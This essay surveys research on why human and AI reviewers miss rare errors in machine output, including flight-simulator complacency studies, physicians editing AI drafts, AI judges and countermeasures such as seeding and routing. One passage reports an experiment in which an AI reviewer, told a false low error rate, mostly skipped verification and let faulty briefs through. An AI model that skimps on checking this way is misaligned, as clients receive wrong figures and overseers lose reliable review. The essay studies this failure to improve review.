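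Psychologists disagree somewhat about how rarity causes these misses. The 2021 paper attributes them to a shift in criterion and finds no evidence in face matching that people stop looking too early. But the 2020 paper notes that people in Papesh's experiments answered faster when they missed a mismatch, which could mean they looked for similarities and stopped once they had found enough. In the two 2020 experiments with photographs taken on different dates, sensitivity also varied with prevalence, unlike in most search experiments, and a shift in criterion alone would not change sensitivity.

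The important result for document review is that people can miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare, even if they know exactly where to look. The size of the effect probably does not carry over from face matching to document review. A face can change a great deal in the ten years that a passport is valid, so a clerk has good reason to excuse a difference. A date of birth should be the same on the passport and the form, so a reviewer who compares the two carefully has little reason to excuse a difference. Experiments that put two faces side by side and ask for a decision on every pair also cannot show how often a reviewer would skip the comparison.

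## People and AI models reviewing machine output

Almost none of the people in these experiments were checking a machine's work, so automation complacency can't explain many of their misses. Psychologists began measuring automation complacency in flight simulators, long before people used AI to extract data from documents.

### Watching a reliable machine

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how many of those the participants noticed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between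 high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The rarity of failures does not explain this well. People with the varying routine met more failures than people whose routine was always good and fewer than people whose routine was always poor, yet they did better than those two groups taken together. Perhaps seeing the routine get worse gave them a reason to keep watching it.

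When monitoring was people's only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of changes in reliability. This is somewhat reassuring, because a document reviewer usually has only one task. But time spent on one document leaves less for the rest of the queue, and a reviewer can gain time by checking less. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias.

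May and colleagues, also in 1993, did find that people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with poor automation, however, they did worse than people who monitored by hand. The comparison does not show whether this was because they trusted the automation or because their targets were rarer. Someone with an automatic routine has to catch only the malfunctions it misses. If the routine handles 60 malfunctions out of 100, that person has 40 to catch, while someone monitoring by hand has all 100.

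Later experiments used automation that failed about as rarely as real systems do. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people again flew by hand while monitoring a display. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation Scerbo supervised, also reports two studies, including one in which people had to notice a single failure over three sessions.

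Bailey found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that people kept getting worse at monitoring the most reliable systems as they gained experience with them. People who reported more trust also monitored less well. Trust may have caused them to miss failures, or missing failures may have left them with fewer reasons to distrust the system. Greater reliability also both made failures rarer and raised trust. These studies are good evidence that people monitor very reliable machines poorly, but weak evidence about why.

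### Physicians and AI drafts

A simulation study by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, is closer to office work. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

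On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed it. That makes at least 52 misses, and the average implies only about 53 in total, so the four drafts must have been about equally hard. One impossible case can't explain the result, whereas two difficult misprints partly explained Ahr's proofreading figures.

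Ninety percent of the physicians nevertheless agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent that they were safe to use. A year earlier, in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) had argued in the medical journal JAMA that clinicians' watchfulness is not a reliable safeguard against AI errors. Biro and colleagues' result supports their argument, at least for drafted messages.

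The study cannot show a low-prevalence effect, because every physician worked at the same prevalence, with errors in four of 18 drafts, or 22 percent. The same physicians might also have missed two thirds of the errors if half the drafts had been wrong, or only one in fifty. The high miss rate at 22 percent suggests that something besides rarity contributed. A physician may notice an error in a fluent reply only by thinking through the case or opening the patient's record, and the physicians' task was to answer messages, not to look for mistakes.

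### Other figures for human reviewers

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how well clinicians find errors in medical text. It reports that physicians in Biro's study caught factual errors and omissions about equally often, between a quarter and a third of each. In a study by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists caught between 42 and 92 percent of missing words in reports, averaging 62 percent. Two physicians who judged whether texts in the MEDEC test set contained an error were right 81 and 69 percent of the time. These two figures combine misses with false alarms, so they do not give a miss rate.

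In *CARE* (2026), a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians checked AI summaries against their source documents and found about half of the omissions. Fox and colleagues consider that figure optimistic. The researchers randomly assigned each document to a version with or without automatic warnings, and the clinicians highlighted about 33 items per review either way. Omissions were evidently common in these summaries, so rarity can't explain why the clinicians missed so many.

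Omissions are hard to find because nothing in the output marks them. If the extraction software leaves the commission field on a payslip form empty, the reviewer has no value to compare and must look over the whole payslip to confirm that it shows no commission. The check becomes a visual search in which the target is usually absent and the reviewer must decide when to stop looking. The search experiments may therefore predict the errors that reviewers miss in blank fields better than those they miss in filled ones.

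None of these studies deliberately compared rare errors with common ones. *RadMatch* (2026) comes closest, though its purpose was to build a test for software that grades radiology reports. It planted zero to seven errors in each report, shuffled the reports, and had two of four radiologists read each one without knowing the plan.

| Errors planted in the report | Errors logged per reading | Logged per planted error, using the middle of the range |
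|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – |
| 1–2 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 | 0.77 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 | 0.70 |

If anything, the radiologists logged a smaller share of the errors when a report had many. The last column is approximate because some logged errors may not have been planted ones. The shuffling matters more, because the radiologists could not know in advance which reports had few errors, and most had at least one, so they read every report expecting mistakes. The result suggests that reviewers catch errors just as well in a document with few of them when the documents around it have many. It does not show what happens when nearly every document is correct.

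The radiologists' judgements of seriousness did vary with the number of errors. They graded 83 percent of the invented findings as insignificant in the reports with the fewest planted errors, and 65 percent in those with the most, although the researchers had intended every planted error to matter clinically. The errors may have differed, but the radiologists may also have been more lenient about a lone mistake in an otherwise good report. A document reviewer with the same tendency would notice a discrepancy and let it pass.

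*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) examines the machine output most like extracted fields. A language model moved the content of free-text radiology reports into templates, and junior doctors compared the results with the originals. They flagged content that the original did not support in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0 percent) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5 percent). Among the 100 reports with the lowest scores, the main error was an incomplete transfer in 63, a wrong or misplaced entry in 29, and invented content in 4.

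The rates of 1.0 and 1.5 percent include only the unsupported content that the doctors noticed. If they missed half of it, the true rates would be 2 and 3 percent. Any firm that measures its software by counting reviewers' corrections also leaves out the errors they miss, and a low-prevalence effect would make this problem worse. As the software improved, reviewers would miss a larger share of its errors, so the firm would overestimate the improvement.

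*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules on AI in New York's courts. A model rule that judges there may adopt requires people to "carefully review" filings they prepared with AI. Williams found that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely people are to catch the failures. Without knowing that likelihood, nobody can say how much protection the required review provides.

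### AI models as reviewers

A firm could also have a second AI model check the output. It would not get bored, but rare errors cause problems for automatic reviewers too.

Fox and colleagues tested AI models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a model scored the faulty note below the correct one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The physicians in Biro's study had shown no such difference.

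Two methods did better by first listing every fact in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. They caught 25 and 37 percent of the notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 3 and 6 percent of the correct ones. A form with fixed fields supplies much of this list in advance, so an AI reviewer should have less trouble with omissions in payslips than in clinical notes.

Changing the wording of the instructions mostly made the models more likely to flag a text as faulty. On a set of texts labelled by physicians, asking whether a text was complete as well as correct raised detection from 88 to 97 percent, but also raised false alarms from 53 to 73 percent. The AUC stayed at about 0.8, so the model's criterion had shifted, but the model was no better at telling faulty texts from sound ones.

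Even with a fixed criterion, a much smaller share of flags are right when errors are rare. The better of the two methods caught 37 percent of faulty notes and flagged 6 percent of correct ones. If half of 1,000 notes were faulty, about 86 percent of its flags would be right. If only ten were faulty, it would flag about four of them along with 61 correct notes, and a reviewer would find a real error about once in every 18 flags.

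*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tests a way to reduce false flags in 1,000 consecutive radiology reports. A model that searched for errors in a single step sent 192 reports to a person. When the researchers added a step that extracted the relevant parts of each report and another that rechecked each suspected error, the number fell to 88. The share of flags that were right more than doubled, with no loss of detection, and the cost per 1,000 reports fell from $9.72 to $5.58. A reviewer who learns that most flags are false may still start to dismiss them quickly.

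### When the stated error rate is wrong

Lijo used an AI reviewer to separate the rarity of errors from the reviewer's belief that they are rare, which the studies of people could not do. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked one-page briefs that AI had drafted. Each brief gave three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin for the second quarter of 2026, nine figures in all. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period, a figure from another company or two transposed digits.

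The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and the software recorded the number of lookups. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of the briefs contained an error.

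When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At 2 percent, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5 percent, it checked every figure in 54 percent of them, and from 10 percent upward it did so in all of them. It rarely checked only some of the figures, although partial checks were useful. When Lijo limited the reviewer to a single lookup, it caught about a third of the errors, because it chose suspicious figures about twice as often as it would have by chance.

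Lijo then kept the true error rate at 30 percent and changed only the rate stated in the instructions. He used the same 40 briefs, 12 of which contained an error, with three versions of the instructions.

| Error rate in the instructions | Average lookups, out of nine needed | Errors missed | Briefs sent out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent (true) | About 9 | 0 of 12 | 0% |
| 3 percent (false) | 1.9 | 9 of 12 | 22.5% |
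| 3 percent, with a warning to treat such claims as unverified | 2.1 | 7 of 12 | 17.5% |

A false statement about the drafter raised the reviewer's miss rate from zero to 75 percent, although the errors were equally common and equally difficult. The whole increase came from the reviewer checking less. It corrected the brief in all 20 cases where it opened a line that exposed the wrong figure, and it had opened no such line in any of the 16 cases where it missed the error.

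The reviewer calculated correctly from a false error rate, so it would be unfair to call this carelessness. If the rate had really been 3 percent, checking nothing would have been the better choice under the costs in the instructions. The warning hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3 percent figure as unverified and then looked up nothing. When the instructions contained no information about the drafter, the reviewer checked every figure in all 20 briefs it received, none of which contained an error.

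Lijo says the experiment provides no evidence about the low-prevalence effect in human search. It used one AI model, and where the reviewer knew the true rate, the low-rate conditions contained almost no errors to miss (none at 2 percent and one at 5 percent). A model that carries out the calculation in its instructions also differs from an employee who has heard that the new software is very good. The experiment is mainly useful for this question because it shows how to separate a stated error rate from a real one while recording effort.

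### Stated reliability, experience and effort

Each review in Lijo's experiment was a separate session with no memory of earlier ones, so the AI reviewer had only the information in its instructions. The people in the flight simulators learned about reliability mainly by watching the machine. In both cases, checking decreased or monitoring got worse. It therefore seems likely that either a manager's praise for the software or months of correct values can lead a reviewer to check too little.

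The role of effort is less certain for human reviewers. AI reviewers always corrected the figure when they opened the right line, but people can look directly at critical information on an automated display without taking it in. People would therefore still miss some errors even if they opened every document, though probably few on clean payslips.

Experience should eventually correct a false statement about the error rate. If the claimed rate is 3 percent and the real rate is 30 percent, a reviewer who properly checks ten briefs has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one error, and would have good reason to doubt the claim. But the correction is slow at the accuracy levels in question. Suppose a manager announces that 1 percent of fields are wrong when the true figure is 2 percent. After 100 fields, the reviewer would expect one error and find two on average, which could easily be chance.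 The difference would become fairly clear only after about 1,000 carefully checked fields, or 200 payslips.

Reviewers also judge the software only by the errors they notice. If 2 percent of fields are wrong and a reviewer misses half of the errors, the software appears to be wrong 1 percent of the time, as the manager announced. If the reviewer then checks less and misses three quarters of the errors, the software appears to be wrong 0.5 percent of the time and seems even more trustworthy. Daily experience would then reinforce the reviewer's belief in the false figure until someone else found the missed errors.

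## Countermeasures that make errors more frequent for the reviewer

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, a firm can raise the prevalence of errors in the review queue without changing how many mistakes the software makes. It can plant known errors in the queue, which is called seeding, or it can let the software approve high-confidence documents and route only the rest to people. Psychologists have tested seeding in visual search for almost twenty years. Nobody seems to have tested whether routing reduces the low-prevalence effect, so the case for it depends on arithmetic and on inference from other experiments.

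### Bursts of common targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of getting people to miss fewer rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of pictures in which targets were common.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched 1,000 luggage x-rays, 2 percent of which contained a target, without learning whether their answers were right. Ten bursts of 40 pictures interrupted the search. Half the pictures in each burst contained a target, and volunteers got feedback on their answers. With these bursts, volunteers missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity stayed about the same. The bursts seem to have kept the volunteers' decision criterion at a level suited to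 common targets.

Chen and Howe also report in the same 2007 paper that decoys partly worked. Volunteers found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool appeared frequently. But putting a water bottle in 44 percent of the pictures did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 percent.

Estimates of how long a burst keeps working vary widely. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the effect wore off within a few dozen trials. In Wolfe's large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, it lasted longer. After a block of 80 images with feedback, in which half the lesions were cancerous, people were more willing to report cancer in their next block. The shift was as large in the second half of that next block as in the first, and Wolfe saw no sign of fading even when a day or more separated the two blocks. It is unclear why the results differ so much.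 How long the effect lasts would matter less to a firm that repeated its bursts often.

Feedback could also do harm. In the skin lesion study, people were less willing to report cancer after a block with feedback in which only 20 percent of the lesions were cancerous. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next block. This fits the larger criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues found in experiments with feedback after every answer. A firm that confirmed every correct approval in an ordinary queue might therefore make its reviewers miss more errors. Prompt feedback seems safer when it is mainly about planted errors.

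### Probes scattered through the work

A burst interrupts the reviewer's real work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers at Michigan State University tested whether single planted targets, called probes, would work as well as a burst when scattered through the task.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes. Ten percent of the 250 ordinary pictures contained a T. Each student did the task once without help and once with 50 extra pictures that came with feedback. For about half the students, the extra pictures formed a single block in the middle, and half of them contained a T. For the others, every extra picture contained a T, and the program scattered them at random among the ordinary ones. The researchers counted hits on the ordinary pictures only.

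Both methods raised the share of Ts that students found by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent throughout. Students also took slightly longer to answer "absent", about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. The experiment shows that a firm could plant errors one at a time, without a special session. However, the scattered probes included twice as many planted targets as the block, so each scattered target may not help as much as each target in the block.

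The second experiment tested whether probes help people find things that the probes do not resemble. 160 students searched for either a T or an O, each present in 10 percent of the ordinary pictures. The researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter.

| Share of probes containing the letter | Gain in hits on that letter, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0% | None (−0.16, compatible with chance) |
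| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

The gain generally grew with the share of matching probes, although it was larger at 50 percent than at 80 percent. The 50 percent figure combines both letters for each student, which makes it steadier and could explain this exception. When all the probes contained one letter, students spent longer on each picture before answering "absent" but got no better at finding the other letter.

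The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why. Thirty-two students searched 24 shapes at a time, and 80 percent of the probes contained one letter and 20 percent the other. Hits rose from 68.0 percent without probes to 75.6 percent with them, so the probes prevented about a quarter of the misses. The share of targets that students failed to look at fell from 17.8 percent to 12.5 percent. The share that they looked at but failed to report did not change reliably.

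Students looked at about the same number of shapes before giving up, 16.8 with probes and 16.5 without, but with probes they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the probes usually contained. The probes apparently made students better at choosing where to look.

This explanation is a little discouraging for document review, because a reviewer comparing one value with its source already knows roughly where to look. Probes might still influence which fields a reviewer compares. For example, a reviewer who kept finding planted errors in amounts might check amounts more reliably but dates no more reliably than before.

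In the fourth experiment, about half of the 81 students received no feedback on the probes. Across both groups, the hit rate rose from 68.7 to 74.4 percent, and the gain did not differ reliably between them. The researchers concluded that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because students without it missed about 30 percent of the probes, and probes cannot change students' expectations if they go unnoticed.

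Students in the feedback group also found more targets overall, 75.1 percent against 68.0 percent in the other group. But these averages include the block without probes, in which neither group got feedback. The feedback group may have contained better searchers, or some of its members may still have been benefiting from feedback in an earlier block. The case for feedback on planted errors is therefore plausible but not very strong.

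None of the four experiments included a condition in which real targets were common, so they don't show how much of the low-prevalence effect the probes removed. Real targets were also more common than errors are in accurate extraction. In the last three experiments, 20 percent of the ordinary pictures contained one of the two letters.

### Planted errors must resemble real ones

The second experiment is the most useful for a firm that wants to plant errors in its review queue. Altered digits are the easiest errors to plant, since a program can change 3,412.50 to 3,421.50 in any number of records. But extraction software also takes values from the wrong line, puts the net total where the gross amount belongs and leaves fields blank. If a firm planted only altered digits, its reviewers might get better at noticing only those errors.

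The match does not have to be exact. The 2007 bursts worked even though their guns and knives were different from the ones in the rest of the task. The Michigan State researchers chose letters with as little in common as possible, and they think varied probes from one category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of it. Nobody knows whether "wrong value" is such a category for document reviewers, or whether a misread digit and a mislabelled total are as different to them as a T and an O.

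A firm could sensibly take its seeds from the software's own past mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The log of reviewers' corrections is a convenient source, but it contains only errors that somebody noticed. If all the seeds came from the log, reviewers would keep rehearsing what they already do well. The firm would also need to include errors found in other ways, such as through a customer complaint or a second check.

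### Fake threats in airports

Many countries require airport security to project fake threats into x-ray images, a form of seeding called threat image projection. When the screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Authorities use the system mainly for training and monitoring, but if the fake threats work as probes do in the laboratory, they should also help screeners find real weapons.

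Donnelly and colleagues mention a published study of screeners at work in which fake threats appeared in 4 percent of images. That is more often than real threats appear, but psychologists would still call it low prevalence. Donnelly and colleagues say only that the fake threats may aid detection.

The Michigan State researchers cite evidence that airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and that screeners found the work more engaging. This evidence is encouraging, but the airports with the system may also differ in their training, equipment or staff. The performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily find out how much of the difference the fake threats explain, or which settings work best.

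Donnelly and colleagues point out that screeners also look for banned items that are not weapons, such as liquids, so they find something more often than participants in many experiments do. A document reviewer who regularly corrects small formatting mistakes may get similar practice at finding things. But finding water bottles did not help people find guns, which suggests that such practice may do little to help a reviewer catch a rare wrong account number.

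### Catch trials against a second reader

Seeding takes reviewers' time that a firm could use in other ways. Chen and Howe compared it with the main alternative in breast screening, a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe asked whether the service would do better with one reader per mammogram, using the time saved for planted cases, which they called catch trials.

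Chen and Howe simulated both systems with students. In the double-screening condition, two people searched each picture, and 4 percent of the pictures contained a target. In the catch-trial condition, one person searched each picture but also got extra pictures that always contained a target, which raised prevalence to 44 percent. The students got feedback only on the extra pictures. Chen and Howe told them in advance what the extra pictures were for, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

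In Chen and Howe's first experiment, the target was a faint T on a noisy background. Catch trials probably raised both hits and false alarms, and there was weak evidence that sensitivity improved. The second experiment used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend testing the method in a clinic.

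The result is less discouraging for a firm with only one reviewer per document. Catch trials did no better than a second reader, but not clearly worse, and Chen and Howe did not compare them with a single unaided reader. The experiments were small, with seven pairs of students in each double-screening condition. The rules for the final decision also differed between conditions. In the catch-trial condition, a suspicious picture could go to two further people in turn and counted as positive if either agreed, which could explain some of the extra false alarms.

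Catch trials add few false alarms in some tasks and many in others, and Chen and Howe suggest that the difference depends on how easily a target can be told from its surroundings. When a target is easy to distinguish, a person can become readier to report it without raising many false alarms. The Ts and Os at Michigan State were easy to distinguish, and so are most values on a clean payslip. When targets and harmless features look alike, as the fuzzy discs did, extra hits come with extra false alarms. Faint scans and handwriting are probably closer to that case.

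### Feedback in a working labelling business

The best evidence from paid work comes from people who label medical images used to train AI models. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, an abnormal type of cell.

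Participants got feedback on only a third of the pictures, the ones with known answers. The other pictures represented the real work, and 20 percent of them showed a blast. The researchers varied only the share of blasts among the pictures with feedback, which was 20 percent for some participants and 50 percent for others.

When 20 percent of the feedback pictures showed blasts, participants missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the blasts in the real work and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 percent of the other cells. When half of the feedback pictures showed blasts, participants missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates became much more even. This raised the share of blasts across all the pictures only from 20 to 30 percent, but the feedback probably made the increase more noticeable.

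The prizes may also have contributed. The leaderboard counted only the pictures with known answers, and participants could not tell which these were until they had answered. To win, they therefore did best to judge every picture as though blasts were as common as in the scored set. A bank could likewise give reviewers an incentive to look for errors by scoring them partly on planted errors.

Epping and colleagues also used known answers without changing what people see. They asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, averaged nine people's answers for each picture, and used the pictures with known answers to correct the averages for bias. Even when blasts were rare in the feedback, the corrected averages missed only about 9 percent of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other cells. When only each person's answers were corrected, individuals still missed about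 60 percent of blasts. The method suits image labelling better than payslips, because few firms would pay nine people to check one form.

They advise keeping two sets of known items, one with plenty of errors for feedback and one for measurement, with errors as rare as they are in the real work. Adding known items to the review queue can both help reviewers and measure their performance, but it also changes that performance.

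### What seeding might gain: an illustration

Suppose a firm has 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain one error each, and adds 80 documents with one planted error each. The reviewer then sees 100 errors in 1,080 documents, so prevalence rises from 2 to about 9 percent. If the hit rate on the real errors rises by 7.6 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking experiment, the reviewer finds about 1.5 more of the 20 real errors. This requires 80 extra reviews, or about 53 for each additional real error found.

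If a review takes one minute, finding one more error takes just under an hour of work. That is worthwhile if a missed error wastes ten hours, as in Lijo's example, but not if it wastes half an hour. It also seems to take less work per error found than a complete second reading. If each of two reviewers missed 30 percent of errors independently, 1,000 extra reviews would find about four more errors, or one for every 240 reviews.

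The 7.6-point gain is the weakest part of this calculation, because the experiments used much heavier seeding than the firm in the example does.

| Experiment | Extra items per 100 ordinary ones | Prevalence before and after | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts, 2007 | 40 | 2% to 16% | Fell | Rose |
| Michigan State, single block | 20 | 10% to 17% | Fell | No reliable change |
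| Michigan State, scattered probes | 20 | 10% to 25% | Fell | No reliable change |
| Michigan State, eye tracking | 33 | 20% to 40% | Fell from 32% to 24% | No reliable change |
| Chen and Howe, fuzzy discs | About 70 | 4% to 44% | Probably fell | Almost tripled |
| The firm in the illustration | 8 | 2% to 9% | Assumed to fall by 7.6 points | Unknown |

However, the seeds in the illustration multiply the prevalence by almost five, while the probes in the eye-tracking experiment only doubled it. If people respond to the relative increase in prevalence, light seeding of a very clean queue could work better than the table suggests. Signal detection theory also gives a more hopeful estimate. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 who weighted misses and false alarms equally, and used the best cut-off for each prevalence, would miss 42 percent of errors at 2 percent prevalence and 23 percent at 9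 percent. At the higher prevalence, this reviewer would find almost four more real errors and wrongly challenge about nine more correct documents.

Seeding can also do harm if reviewers were already checking the right amount. In Lijo's model, exaggerating the error rate makes a worker check for too long. With the payslip figures used earlier (an average of 30 seconds to find an error and ten hours lost if it escapes), a reviewer who believed the error rate was 9 percent when it was really 2 percent would spend about 45 seconds more on each document. The extra checking would take more time than it saved by preventing errors. Seeding therefore makes sense if a firm has evidence that its reviewers miss too many errors, but is harder to justify as a routine precaution.

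### Sending people only the doubtful documents

Routing only doubtful documents to the reviewer raises prevalence without planting errors. If the software picks out 100 doubtful documents from the same 1,000, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors, prevalence in the reviewer's queue rises from 2 to 15 percent. Suppose this cuts the miss rate from 30 to 15 percent. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers showed a similar difference, missing 31 percent of targets at 2 percent prevalence and 19 percent at 10 percent.

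The reviewer would find 12.75 errors on average. Someone who reviewed all 1,000 documents and missed 30 percent of the errors would find 14. Routing finds slightly fewer errors in this illustration, even though it halves the miss rate, because five errors never reach a person. But it needs only a tenth of the reviews. If a second person checked the same 100 documents and missed errors independently of the first, the two would find about 14.7 errors in 200 reviews.

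How well the software sorts documents matters more than how well the reviewer performs. At these miss rates, routing would find as many errors as full review only if the routed documents contained at least about 17 of the 20 errors. If they contained only 15, even a perfect reviewer would find only 15. Jin and colleagues found that a model's own confidence is a poor guide to its errors, so a firm that routed documents by confidence, without outside checks such as a second model, could easily do worse than in the illustration.

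The main danger is errors to which the software assigns high confidence. One system in the John Hancock test gave the same wrong date on 400 cheques. If its confidence had been high, a router would have approved them all, whereas a person reading even a few would probably have noticed the error.

A firm that must have every document checked, as OCBC must, could still sort the documents into two queues. The reviewer would find 12.75 errors in the doubtful queue, as before. The other 900 documents would contain five errors, a prevalence of about 0.6 percent, so the reviewer would probably miss a larger share of those. But even if the reviewer missed half of them, the total found would be 15.25, compared with 14 in a single mixed queue. Sorting would lose its advantage only if the reviewer missed at least 75 percent of the errors in the second queue. Sorting requires no extra reviews, and it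 would give reviewers a real reason to expect errors in the doubtful queue.

The calculation assumes that errors in doubtful documents are as easy to see as other errors. They may be harder to see, since a blurred scan that confuses the software can also confuse a person. Automation complacency might also lead reviewers to treat the second queue as already approved and barely look at it. A firm could test sorting by dividing similar batches between sorted and mixed queues and having someone else check both.

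### Side effects

False alarms are the most common drawback of these methods. They matter less here than in a hospital, because a document reviewer can usually settle a doubt by zooming in. In the seeding illustration, each percentage point added to the false alarm rate would mean about ten more correct documents challenged, to weigh against 1.5 more errors found. That is tolerable if a challenge takes a few seconds, but much less so if the reviewer has to write to a customer for a new copy of a payslip.

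Seeding can also damage trust between reviewers and the firm. Reviewers who know that a poor score leads to retraining may see planted errors as traps. They may also assume that anything odd is a test and handle it less carefully than they would a real problem. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because the students took part for a few hours at most and had no job to lose. Some screeners found fake threats engaging, which suggests that resentment is not inevitable.

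Telling reviewers about the planted errors would probably help, and it need not make the method less effective. Chen and Howe's students knew all about the catch trials and still appeared more willing to report targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that made people more willing to report targets by falsely telling them they had missed some. False feedback requires no planted errors, but staff whose firm had lied to them about their mistakes would be unlikely to believe its feedback afterwards.

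The most serious risk of seeding is that planted errors end up in real records. If the reviewer in the illustration missed 30 percent of errors before seeding and 22.4 percent with it, the reviewer would miss about 18 of the 80 planted errors. Seeding would prevent 1.5 real mistakes but add those 18 to the records if nobody removed them. The system therefore has to label each planted error from the start, keep it in a copy that never writes to a customer's record, and withdraw it whatever the reviewer decides.

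Planted errors can also distort the firm's estimate of its software's accuracy if it calculates that estimate from reviewers' corrections, so it has to exclude them. If the firm trains the next version of the software on approved values, any planted error that a reviewer missed becomes an incorrect training example. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on their participants' labels, and the models reproduced most of the participants' misses. A separate practice batch, with many errors and prompt feedback, would avoid these problems because it never enters the live system. Wolfe's results suggest that the benefit could last for a day or more, but he did not test whether it carries over from an obvious training exercise to real work.

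## Countermeasures that change how people check

A firm can also change how reviewers check documents without changing the mix of documents. It can add a second reviewer, replace the yes-or-no decision with another task, or change what reviewers gain or lose by missing an error. Psychologists have tried most of these remedies on pictures, but almost nobody has tried them on extracted data.

### A second reviewer

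Experiments have had mixed results on whether a second searcher helps when targets are rare. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had two people search the same images. Chen and Howe report that a pair missed no fewer targets than its better member did alone, because the two tended to miss the same targets. In 2021, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips compared single and double reading of mammograms in a laboratory. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than single readers.

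A later paper by Kunar and two other colleagues, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, also cites the 2007 experiment as a success for double reading. Both interpretations could be right. If one person misses 20 percent of targets and another misses 40 percent, a pair that misses 20 percent does better than their average but no better than the first person alone.

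Peltier and Becker describe the 2007 pairs as working together, which may also have mattered. In *Collaboration during visual search* (2007), partners who worked together found fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms than two people who worked alone and had their answers pooled. A firm that mainly wants to catch more errors should probably have its two reviewers work separately.

How much the second reviewer adds depends on whether both people miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 30 percent, and the firm corrects any error that either one reports. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the errors. But suppose half the errors are easy, so that each reviewer misses 10 percent of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50 percent. Each reviewer still misses 30 percent overall, but together they miss 13 percent. If a fifth of the errors are impossible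 to see and each reviewer misses one in eight of the rest, the pair misses 21 percent. For two equally skilled reviewers who work separately,

share missed by both = m² + v

where m is the average miss rate and v is the variance of the miss rate from one error to another.

Radiologists' results look more like the last example than the first. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* used data from three countries to simulate single and paired readers, and counted a mammogram as positive if either reader flagged it. The table gives the results for the least effective pairing method.

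| Country | Missed by one reader | Missed by a pair | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 39.5% | 35.3% | 15.6% |
| England | 21.3% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Norway | 30.5% | 21.2% | 9.3% |

Better pairings would have narrowed these gaps somewhat, and some of the cancers may not have been visible to anyone. Pairing also raised the false alarm rate, which in Norway rose from 5.1 percent to at least 8.0 percent.

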